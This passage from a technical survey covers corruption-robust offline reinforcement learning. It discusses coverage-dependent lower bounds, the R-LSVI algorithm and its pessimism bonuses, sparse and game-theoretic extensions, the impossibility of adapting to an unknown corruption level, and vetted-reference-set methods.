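Another reason robust supervised learning, which predicts a label from features, avoids the factor d is that it measures error as an average over the kind of data it was trained on. The regression guarantee that Zhang and colleagues borrow from it bounds the average squared error, with a corruption term of order ε and no factor of d. In the 50-action example, a learner that takes the log at face value has an average squared error of 0.005, which is the same as in the two-action log and less than ε. The attacked action accounts for only one in 50 of a predictor's cases, but a policy that prefers it takes it every time, so the policy's return depends entirely on an error that barely affects the average.

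### The bound in terms of coverage

The proof depends on the dimension d only through the rare pair's share of the log, which is at most 1/d and often much smaller. For example, with 50 actions, 10,000 records and ε = 0.1%, the adversary can edit ten records. That is 5% of an action's records if the logger took all actions equally often, but half of them if it took that action only 20 times.

Ye and colleagues therefore state their lower bound in terms of how well the data explore. Their coefficient C is a constant for which

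$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_h}\big[(f-f')^2\big]\;\ge\; C\,\|f-f'\|_\infty^2$$

holds at every step h and for any two candidate value functions f and f′, where $\mu_h$ is the distribution of logged pairs at that step. If C is large, two candidates that differ greatly at any pair must also differ noticeably on the data. In a table, the hardest candidates to separate are two that differ only at the rarest pair, so the largest possible C is that pair's share.

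Even a learner who knows the cumulative corruption ζ can face a gap of order ζ/(nC), where n is the number of trajectories. The proof is adapted from Zhang and colleagues' construction, in which a logger chooses actions uniformly and an adversary erases rewards.

The factor H is missing from Ye and colleagues' bound because they scale returns, which makes each reward in their construction either 0 or 1/H. Erasing one reward therefore adds only 1/H to ζ, and erasing the rewards in a share ε of the nH transitions gives ζ = εn. The bound becomes ε/C, or dε if C is about 1/d. Multiplying by H to return to rewards of up to 1 per step recovers dHε.

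The argument also works without false rewards. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, the learner knows the true rewards and the adversary changes only where actions lead. In the hard environment, a trajectory reaches a decision state at any given step with probability roughly 1/H. From there, one of d − 1 candidate actions leads to a goal with probability 1/2 + η, and the others with probability 1/2 − η. Whenever the logger takes the good action, the adversary lowers the probability of reaching the goal to 1/2 − η. All the candidates then look the same, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess reduces its probability of reaching the goal by 2η.

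This yields the lower bound mentioned earlier, which is of order

$$\frac{\zeta_{\max}}{n\,\mathrm{Cov}},$$

where Cov is a coverage coefficient like C, but for transition probabilities instead of value functions. The quantity $\zeta_{\max}$ limits the corruption at any one step, added up over trajectories, and measures it by the relative change in transition probabilities. It is therefore not interchangeable with ζ, which also adds up the steps.

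The paper's algorithm, CR-PMLE, combines pessimism with maximum-likelihood estimates of the transitions. The corruption term in its guarantee is larger than the lower bound by a factor of H. The paper's explanation is that Cov shrinks as 1/H in the hard environment, because few trajectories reach the decision state at any one step. If the logger tries the candidates evenly, Cov is about 1/(dH) and the lower bound becomes $dH\zeta_{\max}/n$. Part of the dependence on the horizon therefore comes through Cov, but this does not close the gap between the two bounds.

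Zhang and colleagues contrasted the offline setting with online learning, where the best lower bound they knew of was of order Hε, without the factor of d. The 2024 paper weakens this contrast. It proves that an online learner's expected total loss over all episodes can be at least $(H-2)(d-1)\zeta_{\max}/64$ if the adversary sees each action before corrupting its outcome. The two results measure corruption differently, so they do not contradict each other, but the 2024 result shows that being able to experiment does not always remove the dependence on dimension.

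### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the worst environment, and its proof depends on a rival action whose value is halfway between the two possible values of the rare action. Many environments are easier. In the 50-action log, 100 reward edits can change the difference between two observed means by at most 0.5. If the best action's true lead is larger than that, it still has the highest observed mean after the attack, apart from chance variation in the sample. The learner can sometimes recognise this from the log, because an action that leads every other by clearly more than 0.5 is the best one, whatever the adversary did to the rewards.

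The proof also needs pairs with unrelated rewards, so that the other 49 actions give no information about the rare one. If the 50 actions are instead doses of one drug, and the expected benefit is a linear function of the dose, the learner has to estimate only an intercept and a slope, so d is 2. If the adversary then falsifies half of the records for one dose, the records for the other 49 contradict the false ones. Sparsity, which Tran and colleagues use, is another such structure. The structure has to be real, though. If the benefit in fact peaks at one dose, a learner that assumes a straight line may reject accurate records as corrupt.

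Trusted data, meaning records the adversary could not corrupt, would also help, but the theorem assumes there are none. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 trusted records of the suspicious action are enough to tell a mean of 0.25 from one of 0.75 with 95% confidence. However, 24 trusted records spread over 50 actions would probably include none of that action.

Zhang and colleagues prove the limit for finding the best policy, and leave open whether the dependence on dimension also affects easier tasks. One is off-policy evaluation, which estimates the return of a given policy from the log. The 50-action example seems to settle the worst case of this task. A policy that always takes the suspicious action is worth either 0.75 or 0.25, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two histories. The question remains open for policies that the log covers well. The other task is imitation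 learning, which copies the logged behaviour and ignores rewards. An attacker would therefore have to falsify states or actions, which this proof does not cover.

The dependence on the horizon is also unsettled. For a log that explores as evenly as possible, Zhang and colleagues' upper bound is of order H³dε, which is H² times the lower bound. Since no policy can lose more than H, the upper bound is informative only if dε is below about 1/H², ignoring constants. With H = 100 and d = 50, ε must be below about 0.0002%, or two altered records in a million. Ye and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for linear MDPs whose corruption terms match up to logarithmic factors, but their adversary acts during data collection and they measure corruption by ζ.

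## Robust least-squares value iteration

The lower bound does not rule out useful guarantees when dε is small, and Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm with such a guarantee. Robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI) modifies pessimistic value iteration by replacing ridge regression with a method that tolerates outliers and by using a bonus that accounts for error from corrupted records as well as random error.

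### The algorithm line by line

R-LSVI takes a log of N transitions, a robust regression method and a bonus $\Gamma_h$. It works as follows:

1. Divide the transitions at random into H batches of N/H, one batch for each step of the episode.
2. Set $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$ and start at the last step, h = H.
3. For each transition (s, a, r, s′) in batch h, compute the target $y = r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$. Fit y as a linear function of φ(s, a) by robust regression, which gives the weights $\hat w_h$.
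4. Set $\hat Q_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \hat w_h - \Gamma_h(s,a)$, and clip it to the possible range, from 0 to H − h + 1.
5. In each state, take the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and let $\hat V_h(s)$ be that highest value.
6. Move back one step and repeat from line 3 until h = 1 is done.

The batches are random samples, so a transition recorded at step 3 may end up in the batch for step 40. This is valid because rewards and transition probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' setting are the same at every step. Random sampling also prevents an adversary from concentrating all its corruption on one step's regression, since about a fraction ε of every batch is corrupted.

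Splitting the log mainly helps the proof. The learner fits $\hat V_{h+1}$ without using batch h, so on clean data $\hat V_{h+1}$ is independent of that batch. If the learner reused the whole log at every step, the proof would have to cover every value function it might have fitted, which adds a factor of √d. However, splitting leaves each regression with only 1/H of the records. Independence also holds exactly only if the data are clean or the adversary is oblivious. An adversary who has read the log can choose false records that depend on genuine ones in other batches, and the proof would need an extra step to cover this.

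### What the regression oracle guarantees

Zhang and colleagues assume a regression oracle, meaning any regression method with a stated guarantee, so that a better method can be substituted later. In the clean data, each target is a linear function $x^\top w^*$ of a feature vector x of length at most 1, plus zero-mean, light-tailed (sub-Gaussian) noise of scale γ. An adversary then replaces a fraction ε of the n records, including their features.

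If the data cover every direction, with smallest eigenvalue at least ξ, the oracle's weights satisfy

$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{poly}(d)}}{\xi\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{\xi}.$$

Without that coverage, the oracle limits only the average squared prediction error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(x^\top(\hat w - w^*))^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{n} + \gamma^2\varepsilon.$$

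Both hold with high probability, up to constants and logarithmic factors. In R-LSVI, γ is at most σ + H, where σ is the scale of the reward noise and H is the largest possible next-step value.

Zhang and colleagues point to robust statistics for methods with such guarantees. In *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018) show that no method can offer a non-trivial guarantee without assumptions about the data distribution. They assume that the features are hypercontractive, which roughly means that the variance in any direction doesn't come from a few rare, large values. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, make the same assumption and achieve the best possible rate in polynomial time, an error of order $\varepsilon^{2-2/k}$, where k is the number of moments that the assumption controls. They prove this rate for noise that is independent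 of the features or whose moments are negatively correlated with those of the features. Logged rewards need not meet either condition, because their noise depends on the action. For example, an action that succeeds half the time has noisier rewards than one that succeeds 90% of the time.

Hypercontractivity is also a poor assumption for rarely logged actions. One check is the ratio of a feature's fourth moment to the square of its second moment, which is 3 for a Gaussian feature. In the two-action log, the feature that marks the rare action equals 1 in 2% of the records and 0 in the rest, so its ratio is 0.02/0.0004 = 50. Guarantees that rely on hypercontractivity weaken as this ratio grows, so they are weakest for the records that a targeted attacker would choose.

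The published version of Zhang and colleagues' paper adds that ordinary least squares already meets the oracle assumption if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Robust regression protects against values far outside that range, such as a reward of a million. When false rewards look like real ones, its guarantee is of the same order as that of ordinary least squares, and any further protection has to come from the bonus.

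### Uniform coverage

Under uniform coverage, R-LSVI needs no bonus. The oracle limits the error in $\hat Q_h$ at every state-action pair, so no pair can look much better than it is. If every action value is off by at most e, acting greedily costs at most 2He over an episode. With e of order (σ + H)ε/ξ, the corruption term in the suboptimality gap is of order

$$\frac{H(\sigma+H)\,\varepsilon}{\xi},$$

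or H²ε/ξ when the noise scale is no larger than H. A second term, for chance, shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem has one more factor of H, which is why the comparison with the lower bound used an upper bound of order H³dε. The extra factor seems unnecessary in their proof. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves the smaller bound for games, and this covers ordinary MDPs, which are games where the second player has only one action. For a log that explores as evenly as possible, the upper bound is then H²dε, or H times the lower bound. With H = 100 and d = 50, this bound is informative up to about 200 altered records in a million, instead of two.

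The corruption term does not depend on N, so it remains even with infinite data. Zhang and colleagues call it an unimprovable gap in their preprint, but restrict this claim to "the proposed algorithm" in the published version. The restriction is right, because an upper bound cannot show that an error must occur. The lower bound does show that every algorithm must incur an error, but only one of order dHε.

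The guarantee also requires ε to be at most ξ, because otherwise the adversary can corrupt all of the data in the least-covered direction. Even when ε is below ξ, the guarantee may not rule out any possible loss. The two-action log has uniform coverage with ξ = 0.02, the share of the rare action, and ε = 0.01, so ε/ξ = 0.5. This equals the error the adversary caused by raising the rare action's mean from 0.4 to 0.9. The bound on the loss is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the largest loss possible, and a learner without a bonus does choose the wrong action.

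### Repairing the two-action example

For an action that makes up a share p of the log, the effective contamination is at most ε/p. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the adversary can shift the observed mean by at most the same amount, so subtracting ε/p from each lower bound makes the interval valid again. The amount subtracted is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 for the rare action and 0.01/0.98 ≈ 0.01 for the common one.

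In the tabular case, the allowance in Zhang and colleagues' bonus is instead $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$, ignoring constants. This is 0.71 for the rare action and 0.10 for the common one.

| Allowance for corruption | Lower bound, rare action | Lower bound, common action | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.59 | rare (wrong) |
| ε/p | 0.30 | 0.58 | common (right) |
| √(ε/p) | 0.10 | 0.49 | common (right) |

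Both allowances correct the mistake, but the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 with ε/p and at most 0.23 with the square root. Each bound is twice the bonus of the common action. More data would reduce the bounds only to 0.02 and 0.20.

The allowance ε/p also works if the adversary replaces whole records. Adding *a* records to an action and removing *b* others moves its observed mean by at most the larger of *a* and *b*, divided by the number of records the action has afterwards. The invented third action, with 100 successes in 100 records, has a share of 1%, so its allowance is 1 and its lower bound falls below 0. The same happens to the rare action if the adversary deletes 100 of its failures.

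This protection can hurt the learner when the data are clean. If nobody touched the log and the rare action's true mean is 0.9, the learner sees the same data, takes the common action and loses 0.3 per decision. The theorem does not rule this out, because κ is 50 for a comparison policy that takes the rare action, and the limit on the loss exceeds 1. The allowance already keeps the learner away from a good but rarely logged action, so an attacker with that aim has little left to do.

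A sharper allowance can also change which action the learner chooses. Suppose a large, clean log contains one action with mean 0.8 and share p = 10%, and another with mean 0.65 and share p = 90%. At ε = 1%, subtracting ε/p gives 0.70 and 0.64, so the learner takes the better action. Subtracting √(ε/p) instead gives 0.48 and 0.54, so it takes the worse one.

### Where the square root comes from

Without uniform coverage, the oracle limits only the average squared error, to about γ²ε. One pair with share p may account for all of it. Its own squared error can then be as large as γ²ε/p, and its error as large as $\gamma\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$. For features in general, the same step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and gives a bonus that, apart from constants and the terms for chance, has the form

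$$\Gamma_h(s,a) \approx H\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

Here $\Lambda_h$ is three fifths of the batch's average feature covariance plus (ε + λ)I, where λ is a small term that shrinks with N. The ε term guards against false states and actions. Features have length at most 1, so replacing a fraction ε of the records changes the covariance in any direction by at most ε.

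The guarantee then follows from the theorem on valid bonuses. For a comparison policy with relative condition number κ, the average of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ along its path is at most $\sqrt{5d\kappa}$. The corruption term in the gap is

$$\big((\sigma+H)H + H^2\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon},$$

which is of order $H^2 d\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$. It holds for every comparison policy, each with its own κ, and the learner does not need to know κ. It does need ε, or an upper limit on it, to compute the bonus.

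These results give rates rather than numbers to use in practice. In the two-action log, the theorem's stated factors give the common action an allowance of 0.56 instead of 0.10, before any allowance for chance. Its lower bound is then 0.04, compared with 0 for the rare action. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant, and a value only slightly above 1 would make both lower bounds 0.

The square root is avoidable in the tabular setting with bounded rewards. The average of ε/p along the comparison policy's path is at most dκε, because each of the d pairs contributes at most κε. The valid-bonus theorem then gives a gap of order H²dκε, linear in ε. In the two-action log, 100 edits cause an average squared error of 0.005, half of the ε that the oracle allows, and the difference is much larger for more common actions. The oracle's guarantee is loose because it has to hold for the worst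 possible share, p = ε.

For general features, the counterpart of ε/p is

$$H\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-2}\phi(s,a)},$$

a bonus that Lykouris and colleagues had used for online learning. Zhang and colleagues compared the two shapes in a simulation with N = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. They drew three-dimensional features from a truncated Gaussian whose covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1 and $\lambda_{\min}$, and made $\lambda_{\min}$ smaller and smaller. As a yardstick, they computed the largest error that an adversary could cause by changing the targets of 1% of the records by up to 2H each, without touching states or actions.

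With good coverage, the linear bonus was only slightly larger than this worst error, while the square-root bonus was clearly too large. As $\lambda_{\min}$ fell, the square-root bonus barely changed and the worst error stayed bounded, but the linear bonus rose steeply. The linear bonus levels off only at Nε = 10,000, although no value in this problem exceeds 1, and this ceiling rises with the size of the dataset.

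The square-root bonus is stable partly because the test points came from the same distribution as the log. Over that distribution, $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ averages at most $d$, so the average bonus cannot exceed $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, or about 0.17, even if one direction is poorly covered. A policy that often goes in the poorly covered direction would have a larger bonus, and κ measures this effect.

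Zhang and colleagues left open whether a better bonus could make the general bound linear in ε. Ye and colleagues later obtained bounds linear in their own measure, ζ, by weighting each record according to its uncertainty.

### More features than records

All of these bounds, and the amount of data they require, depend on d. If d exceeds N, the bounds are vacuous even without corruption. Tran and colleagues study sparse problems, where only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and s is much smaller than d. In their setting, an adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of the trajectories.

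Under uniform coverage, value iteration still works. With a polynomial-time sparse robust regression, the corruption term is of order $H^3 s\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\xi$, and d affects only the sampling-error term, where it appears inside a logarithm. Tran and colleagues scale features so that each entry, instead of the whole vector, is at most 1. They calculate that Zhang and colleagues' bound grows as $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon/\xi$ under this scaling. Leaving out constants and powers of H, the sparse bound is smaller only if d exceeds s²/ε, which is 2,500 features when s = 5 and ε = 1%. The sparse method's main advantage is that it needs far fewer records.

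Under single-policy coverage, the bonus becomes a problem because the learner does not know where the true and estimated weights differ. Each has at most s non-zero entries, so they differ in at most 2s entries. If the learner knew which entries these were, it could compute the bonus from those features alone. Instead, a valid bonus has to assume the worst set of 2s features for each state-action pair.

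For example, suppose a one-step problem has 1,000 actions, each with its own feature and equally common in the log, and only five have nonzero reward. The estimate can be wrong about at most ten actions. For any fixed set of ten, the quantity $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ under the square root, restricted to those features, averages 10 over the log. But any action might be one of the ten, so the bonus has to treat every action as if it were. This raises the average from 10 to 1,000, or from 2s to d, which removes the benefit of sparsity.

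In Tran and colleagues' example, features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Choosing the worst set at each point adds about s/λ to the squared term, where λ is a regularisation constant that shrinks as the log grows. They conclude that the guarantee breaks down. However, a fixed set already contributes s/λ in that example, so choosing the set at each point only doubles that contribution. The 1,000-action problem supports their conclusion better. In both examples the proof fails, but neither shows that value iteration must choose badly.

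Value iteration needs a bonus at every state-action pair because it computes all the action values first and then takes the highest, which favours pairs whose values are overestimated. In an actor-critic method, the actor first proposes a policy, and the critic then computes a pessimistic value for that policy alone. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021) developed this approach for clean data in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic makes the policy's value at the starting state as low as possible by shifting the regression weights within their margin of error, rather than by subtracting a bonus.

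Tran and colleagues' critic solves

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_H}\; \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s_1)\,\phi(s_1,a)^\top w_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w_h - \mathcal{R}^{\pi}_h(w_{h+1})\|_{\hat\Sigma_h} \le \alpha_h, \quad \|w_h\|_0 \le s,$$

together with a limit on the size of the weights. $\mathcal{R}^{\pi}_h(w_{h+1})$ is the robust regression estimate for step h when π acts from the next step on, $\hat\Sigma_h$ is the feature covariance in the data, and $\|w_h\|_0$ counts non-zero entries. The radius $\alpha_h$ includes a term for ε, so this is a confidence set that the learner has widened to allow for corruption. The actor then raises the probability of actions to which the critic gives high values, and the two repeat this for N rounds.

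The critic's value is pessimistic only at the starting state and may be too high elsewhere. Pessimism at the starting state is enough because the policy was fixed before the critic chose the weights. In the 1,000-action problem, the critic can lower its estimates for at most a few actions at a time.

This does not help against an attack on one rare action. In the two-action log, a constraint of this kind with $\alpha^2 = \varepsilon$ lets the critic lower the rare action's mean by any δ with 0.02 δ² ≤ 0.01. The largest such δ is 0.71, the same as the square-root allowance.

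Tran and colleagues' bounds under single-policy coverage depend on the regression oracle:

| Oracle | Corruption term | At ε = 1%, the factor that depends on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically optimal, no efficient algorithm | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s\,\varepsilon}$ | 0.10 |
| Runs in polynomial time | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s}\;\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |

With the efficient oracle, this factor returns to 0.10 only when ε falls to 0.01%, so the method tolerates a hundredth as much corruption as with the optimal oracle. The optimal oracle searches over subsets of features and records, which is intractable in general. With either oracle, the sampling-error term shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many trajectories.

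The whole method is not efficient even with the efficient oracle, because the critic still has to find the best weights with at most s non-zero entries. Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time solution to this problem without further assumptions about the data. Dropping the constraint on non-zero entries would bring back a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa d}$.

### Two-player zero-sum games

Nika and colleagues extend R-LSVI to two-player zero-sum games. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. At each step the algorithm computes a low estimate of the values for the maximising player and a high estimate for the minimising player, and solves the resulting matrix game for each. Even without corruption, the log must cover both the equilibrium and every deviation from it by one player, since the learner cannot otherwise tell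 whether a player would gain by deviating. This gives an attacker a larger set of rarely logged actions to choose from. The lower bound is again of order Hdε. The upper bound is of order H²dε if the corrupted log has uniform coverage, or if it covers the equilibrium and its deviations and the adversary has not altered states or actions. If only the clean log has the narrower coverage and the adversary may alter anything, the bound rises to $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A different bonus, valid when no feature vector is too short, gives H²d³ε, which is smaller whenever d³ε is below 1. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar dependence on coverage for games with any number of players, where the log contains preferences instead of rewards. Its bound is almost linear in ε under uniform coverage and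 of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the log covers only an equilibrium and its deviations.

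## When the corruption level is unknown

R-LSVI needs a value for ε to set its bonus, but a hospital or a review site rarely knows what share of its records is false. Ideally, an algorithm that isn't given ε would still find the best policy when the data is clean and lose only a little when the data is slightly corrupt. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is impossible without full coverage.

### The impossibility theorem

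Take any learner whose suboptimality gap on clean data tends to zero as the log grows. For every ε above 0 and up to 1/2, there is an environment with mean rewards between 0 and 1, and an adversary with budget ε, such that

$$V_1^{\tilde\pi}(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

with probability at least 1/4. The earlier lower bound, of order dHε, shrinks with ε, but this loss does not. The theorem holds even if the learner knows that the adversary altered either a given share ε of the records or none at all.

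The proof needs only one state and two actions. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 records concern action 1 and all show a reward of 1, while action 2 averages 0.5 over the other 9,800. Two histories fit this log:

- Nobody touched the log, and action 1 always pays 1.
- Action 1 always pays 0, and the adversary altered all 200 of its records, so ε is 2%.

A learner whose error vanishes on clean data must take action 1, because the first history is possible. If the second history is true, the learner loses 0.5. Poor coverage does not explain this loss, because the better action makes up 98% of the records, as in the earlier two-action log.

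A learner that assumes ε = 2% takes action 2. That action is correct in the second history but loses 0.5 in the first, where κ is 50 and R-LSVI's guarantee allows a loss that large. Either assumption gives a reasonable learner, but no learner can determine from the log which assumption is right, because the log is the same in both histories.

The theorem gives a probability because the number of records of action 1 varies from log to log, and the adversary can alter all of them in only about half of the logs. The loss is also smaller if action 1 is more common. If action 1 makes up a share p of the log, the loss is ε/(2p), so a share of 4% would reduce it to 0.25.

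A smaller ε requires a longer log, because the log must contain enough false records of action 1 to raise its lower confidence bound above that of action 2. Eight records are enough if all of them show success, since they give action 1 a 95% Hoeffding lower bound of 0.52, compared with 0.49 for action 2. Eight false records make up 0.08% of a log of 10,000.

### The cost of a wrong guess

In the original two-action log, the adversary altered 1% of the records and raised the rare action's mean from 0.4 to 0.9. If the learner assumes ε = 0.2%, it subtracts 0.002/0.02 = 0.1 from the rare action's lower bound, which falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The common action's bound is 0.58, so the learner still chooses the rare action and loses 0.2 per decision.

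Any guess above about 0.45% would have led to the right choice here, but the rare action's interval includes its true mean only if the guess is at least about 0.8%. A low guess does the most harm when an action's share of the log equals the true ε. The adversary can then corrupt all of that action's records and shift its mean by up to 1, while the learner allows for a shift of only the guess divided by ε. With a guess of 0.2% and a true level of 1%, the learner allows for a shift of 0.2, leaving a possible error of 0.8 unaccounted for.

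An allowance for corruption can keep the learner away from a good but rare action even on clean data, and a guess that is too high makes this worse. Suppose a large, clean log contains two actions with means of 0.9 and 0.6, and the better one is the rarer. The learner takes the better action only if its lead of 0.3 exceeds the difference between the two allowances. Leaving out chance error, this requires the following shares:

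| Assumed ε | Smallest share of the log at which the learner takes the better action |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 23% |

A treatment that doctors gave to 2% of patients would pass at an assumed ε of 0.1% but not at 1%. If the true level is 0.1%, a learner that assumes 1% gives up 0.3 per decision to guard against an adversary who could have moved that treatment's mean by at most 0.05.

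### Estimates can adapt, but confidence sets cannot

Statisticians have studied the same problem in estimation rather than decision-making, and they found that not knowing ε harms an estimate much less than the confidence interval around it. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general method for estimation when ε is unknown. They run a robust estimator with a series of guesses for ε, each smaller than the last by a fixed ratio. Every guess above the true level yields an estimate within a known distance of the truth. They then keep the estimate from the smallest guess that is consistent with all larger guesses, meaning that no two of these estimates differ by more than their combined error limits. Its error is at most about three times what it would be if ε were known.

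A wrong guess of the corruption level often makes little difference. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested guesses from 1% to 46% when the true level was 20%. Most of the estimators performed almost identically across that range, and only one got worse when the guess was too low.

The method of Jain and colleagues does not help a pessimistic learner much, because it produces a good estimate without a measure of its error. The learner's bonus has to be at least as large as that error, and the bound on the error still depends on the true ε, which is unknown.

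Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) show in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* that, with rewards of 0 or 1, an unknown corruption level can keep a confidence interval wide however many observations there are. If 10% of the observations are ones, the true success rate may be 10%, or it may be 0 with 10% false records, so an interval that is valid in both cases must be at least 0.1 wide. If there are no ones and ε is below one half under Huber's model, a short interval next to 0 suffices. The same holds next to 1 for a sequence of only ones, and with 200 ones the interval would start at about 0.93. The 200 successes of action 1 do not justify such an interval, because the adversary may have written all of them.

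Intervals for the mean of a Gaussian do shrink, but extremely slowly. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, found that the best possible width grows from order $1/\sqrt n + \varepsilon$ when ε is known to order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

when it is not. The first term remains even if the data are perfectly clean. Ignoring constants, a width of 0.1 takes 100 observations if the statistician knows that they are clean, and about $10^{43}$ otherwise.

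In d dimensions, an unknown ε also makes confidence sets harder to compute. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, point out that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the mean at the optimal rate without knowing ε. But they prove that, even when ε is known to be at most 5%, a broad class of algorithms needs $d^{\Omega(m)}$ samples to produce a confidence set of width $1/\sqrt m$. Halving the width therefore roughly quadruples the exponent.

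An unknown corruption level remains a problem for confidence intervals even when the adversary is weaker. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, consider an adversary who can shift the means of some observations but not the measurement noise. If the noise scale σ is also unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order $\sigma n^{-1/8}$. For 10,000 observations that is about 0.3σ, compared with 0.01σ for clean data. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) studies linear regression where only the noise is contaminated. Estimates can then converge to the truth even with ε close to 1, but computing an interval from their error bound still requires knowing ε.

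These results concern samples from one distribution and do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a better regression method will not be enough. Ye and colleagues listed an unknown corruption level as an open problem in 2023. The critic that Tran and colleagues use under single-policy coverage still has a radius that depends on ε.

### Coverage and fresh interaction

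Under uniform coverage, R-LSVI sets its bonus to zero and uses neither ε nor ξ. Suppose a log contains each of ten actions equally often. An adversary with ε = 0.1% can change the difference between two observed means by at most 0.01, and one with ε = 1% by at most 0.1. Either way, the learner takes the action with the highest observed mean, and apart from sampling error it loses no more than that amount. It therefore doesn't need ε to choose well, though it would need ε to bound its loss.

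Zhang and colleagues note that the regression method must not require ε either. Ordinary least squares meets this condition when rewards are bounded. Jain and colleagues leave open whether their method applies to robust regression in general.

The dataset in the impossibility proof also covers both actions, but its ξ is at most ε, so R-LSVI's guarantee is vacuous for it.

An online learner can create the coverage it lacks. In the two-history example, it could try each action 500 times. If action 1 is worthless and an adversary alters 2% of the 1,000 trials, all 20 of them on action 1, its observed mean rises only to 0.04, far below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues cite an online algorithm, natural policy gradient, that finds a policy within order $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$ of the best for any unknown ε, but it needs an exploration policy that already visits the relevant states. Without one, the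 best result they knew of also does not require knowing ε, but it tolerates an ε of at most order $1/\sqrt T$ over T episodes, or roughly 0.1% for a million episodes.

### A vetted reference set

If the learner cannot experiment, a few trustworthy records can replace new trials. In the two-history example, one genuine record of action 1 would be enough to tell the two histories apart, because the action yields a reward either always or never. However, a random sample of 100 vetted records would contain no record of action 1 about 13% of the time.

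*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) uses vetted data to decide which trajectories to trust. It first trains a classifier to tell vetted trajectories from those in the main log. If the classifier gives a trajectory probability q of being vetted, its weight is q/(1 − q), limited to between 0.001 and 2. The policy then learns to imitate the main log using these weights. With a perfect classifier, q/(1 − q) equals the trajectory's density under clean data divided by its density in the log, so weighting by this ratio recovers the clean distribution.

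The method does not take ε, the fraction of corrupt trajectories, as an input, but its upper limit of 2 on the weights assumes that ε is at most 50%. Clean trajectories may need weights of up to 1/(1 − ε), so the guarantee is independent of ε only within that range. A log with 80% corruption would need a limit of 5.

Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated robot tasks, with between 20% and 100% of the trajectories corrupted. At up to 60% corruption, it kept over 80% of its performance on clean data. Ordinary cloning fell below half at about 40% corruption, according to their text, although the linear formula they fit to its decline puts that point above 60%. When they added noise to the actions in every HalfCheetah trajectory, the weighted version still scored over 10,000, against about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. This is puzzling, because the method had no clean trajectories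 to weight more heavily, and the theory assumes that some exist.

The reference set was also large, at 20% of the expert trajectories. The baselines do not include a policy that simply imitates the reference set, which would be a natural comparison. The attacks were untargeted. They inverted rewards, shuffled next states, or added noise to states or actions, and most of these changes make a whole trajectory look unusual. A classifier may well miss an attack that changes only a few steps.

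If the vetted reference set is itself poisoned, the weights leave some corruption in the training data. Suppose that 40% of the log and 10% of the reference set are corrupt in the same way. A perfect classifier then gives clean trajectories a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and corrupt ones a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Corrupt trajectories end up with 10% of the total weight, the same as their share of the reference set. This is still better than 40%, but the attacker can now influence the weights by corrupting far fewer trajectories, such as five in a reference set of 50.

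The upper limit on the weights reduces the harm from a reference set that is more corrupt than the log. If 1% of the log and 10% of the reference set are corrupt, the corrupt trajectories in the log would get a weight of 10. The limit cuts this to 2, so they receive about 2% of the total weight. But low weights protect the policy only in states that clean trajectories also reach. In other states, a flexible enough policy will copy the corrupt trajectories even at a weight of 0.001.

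### How practitioners set the level

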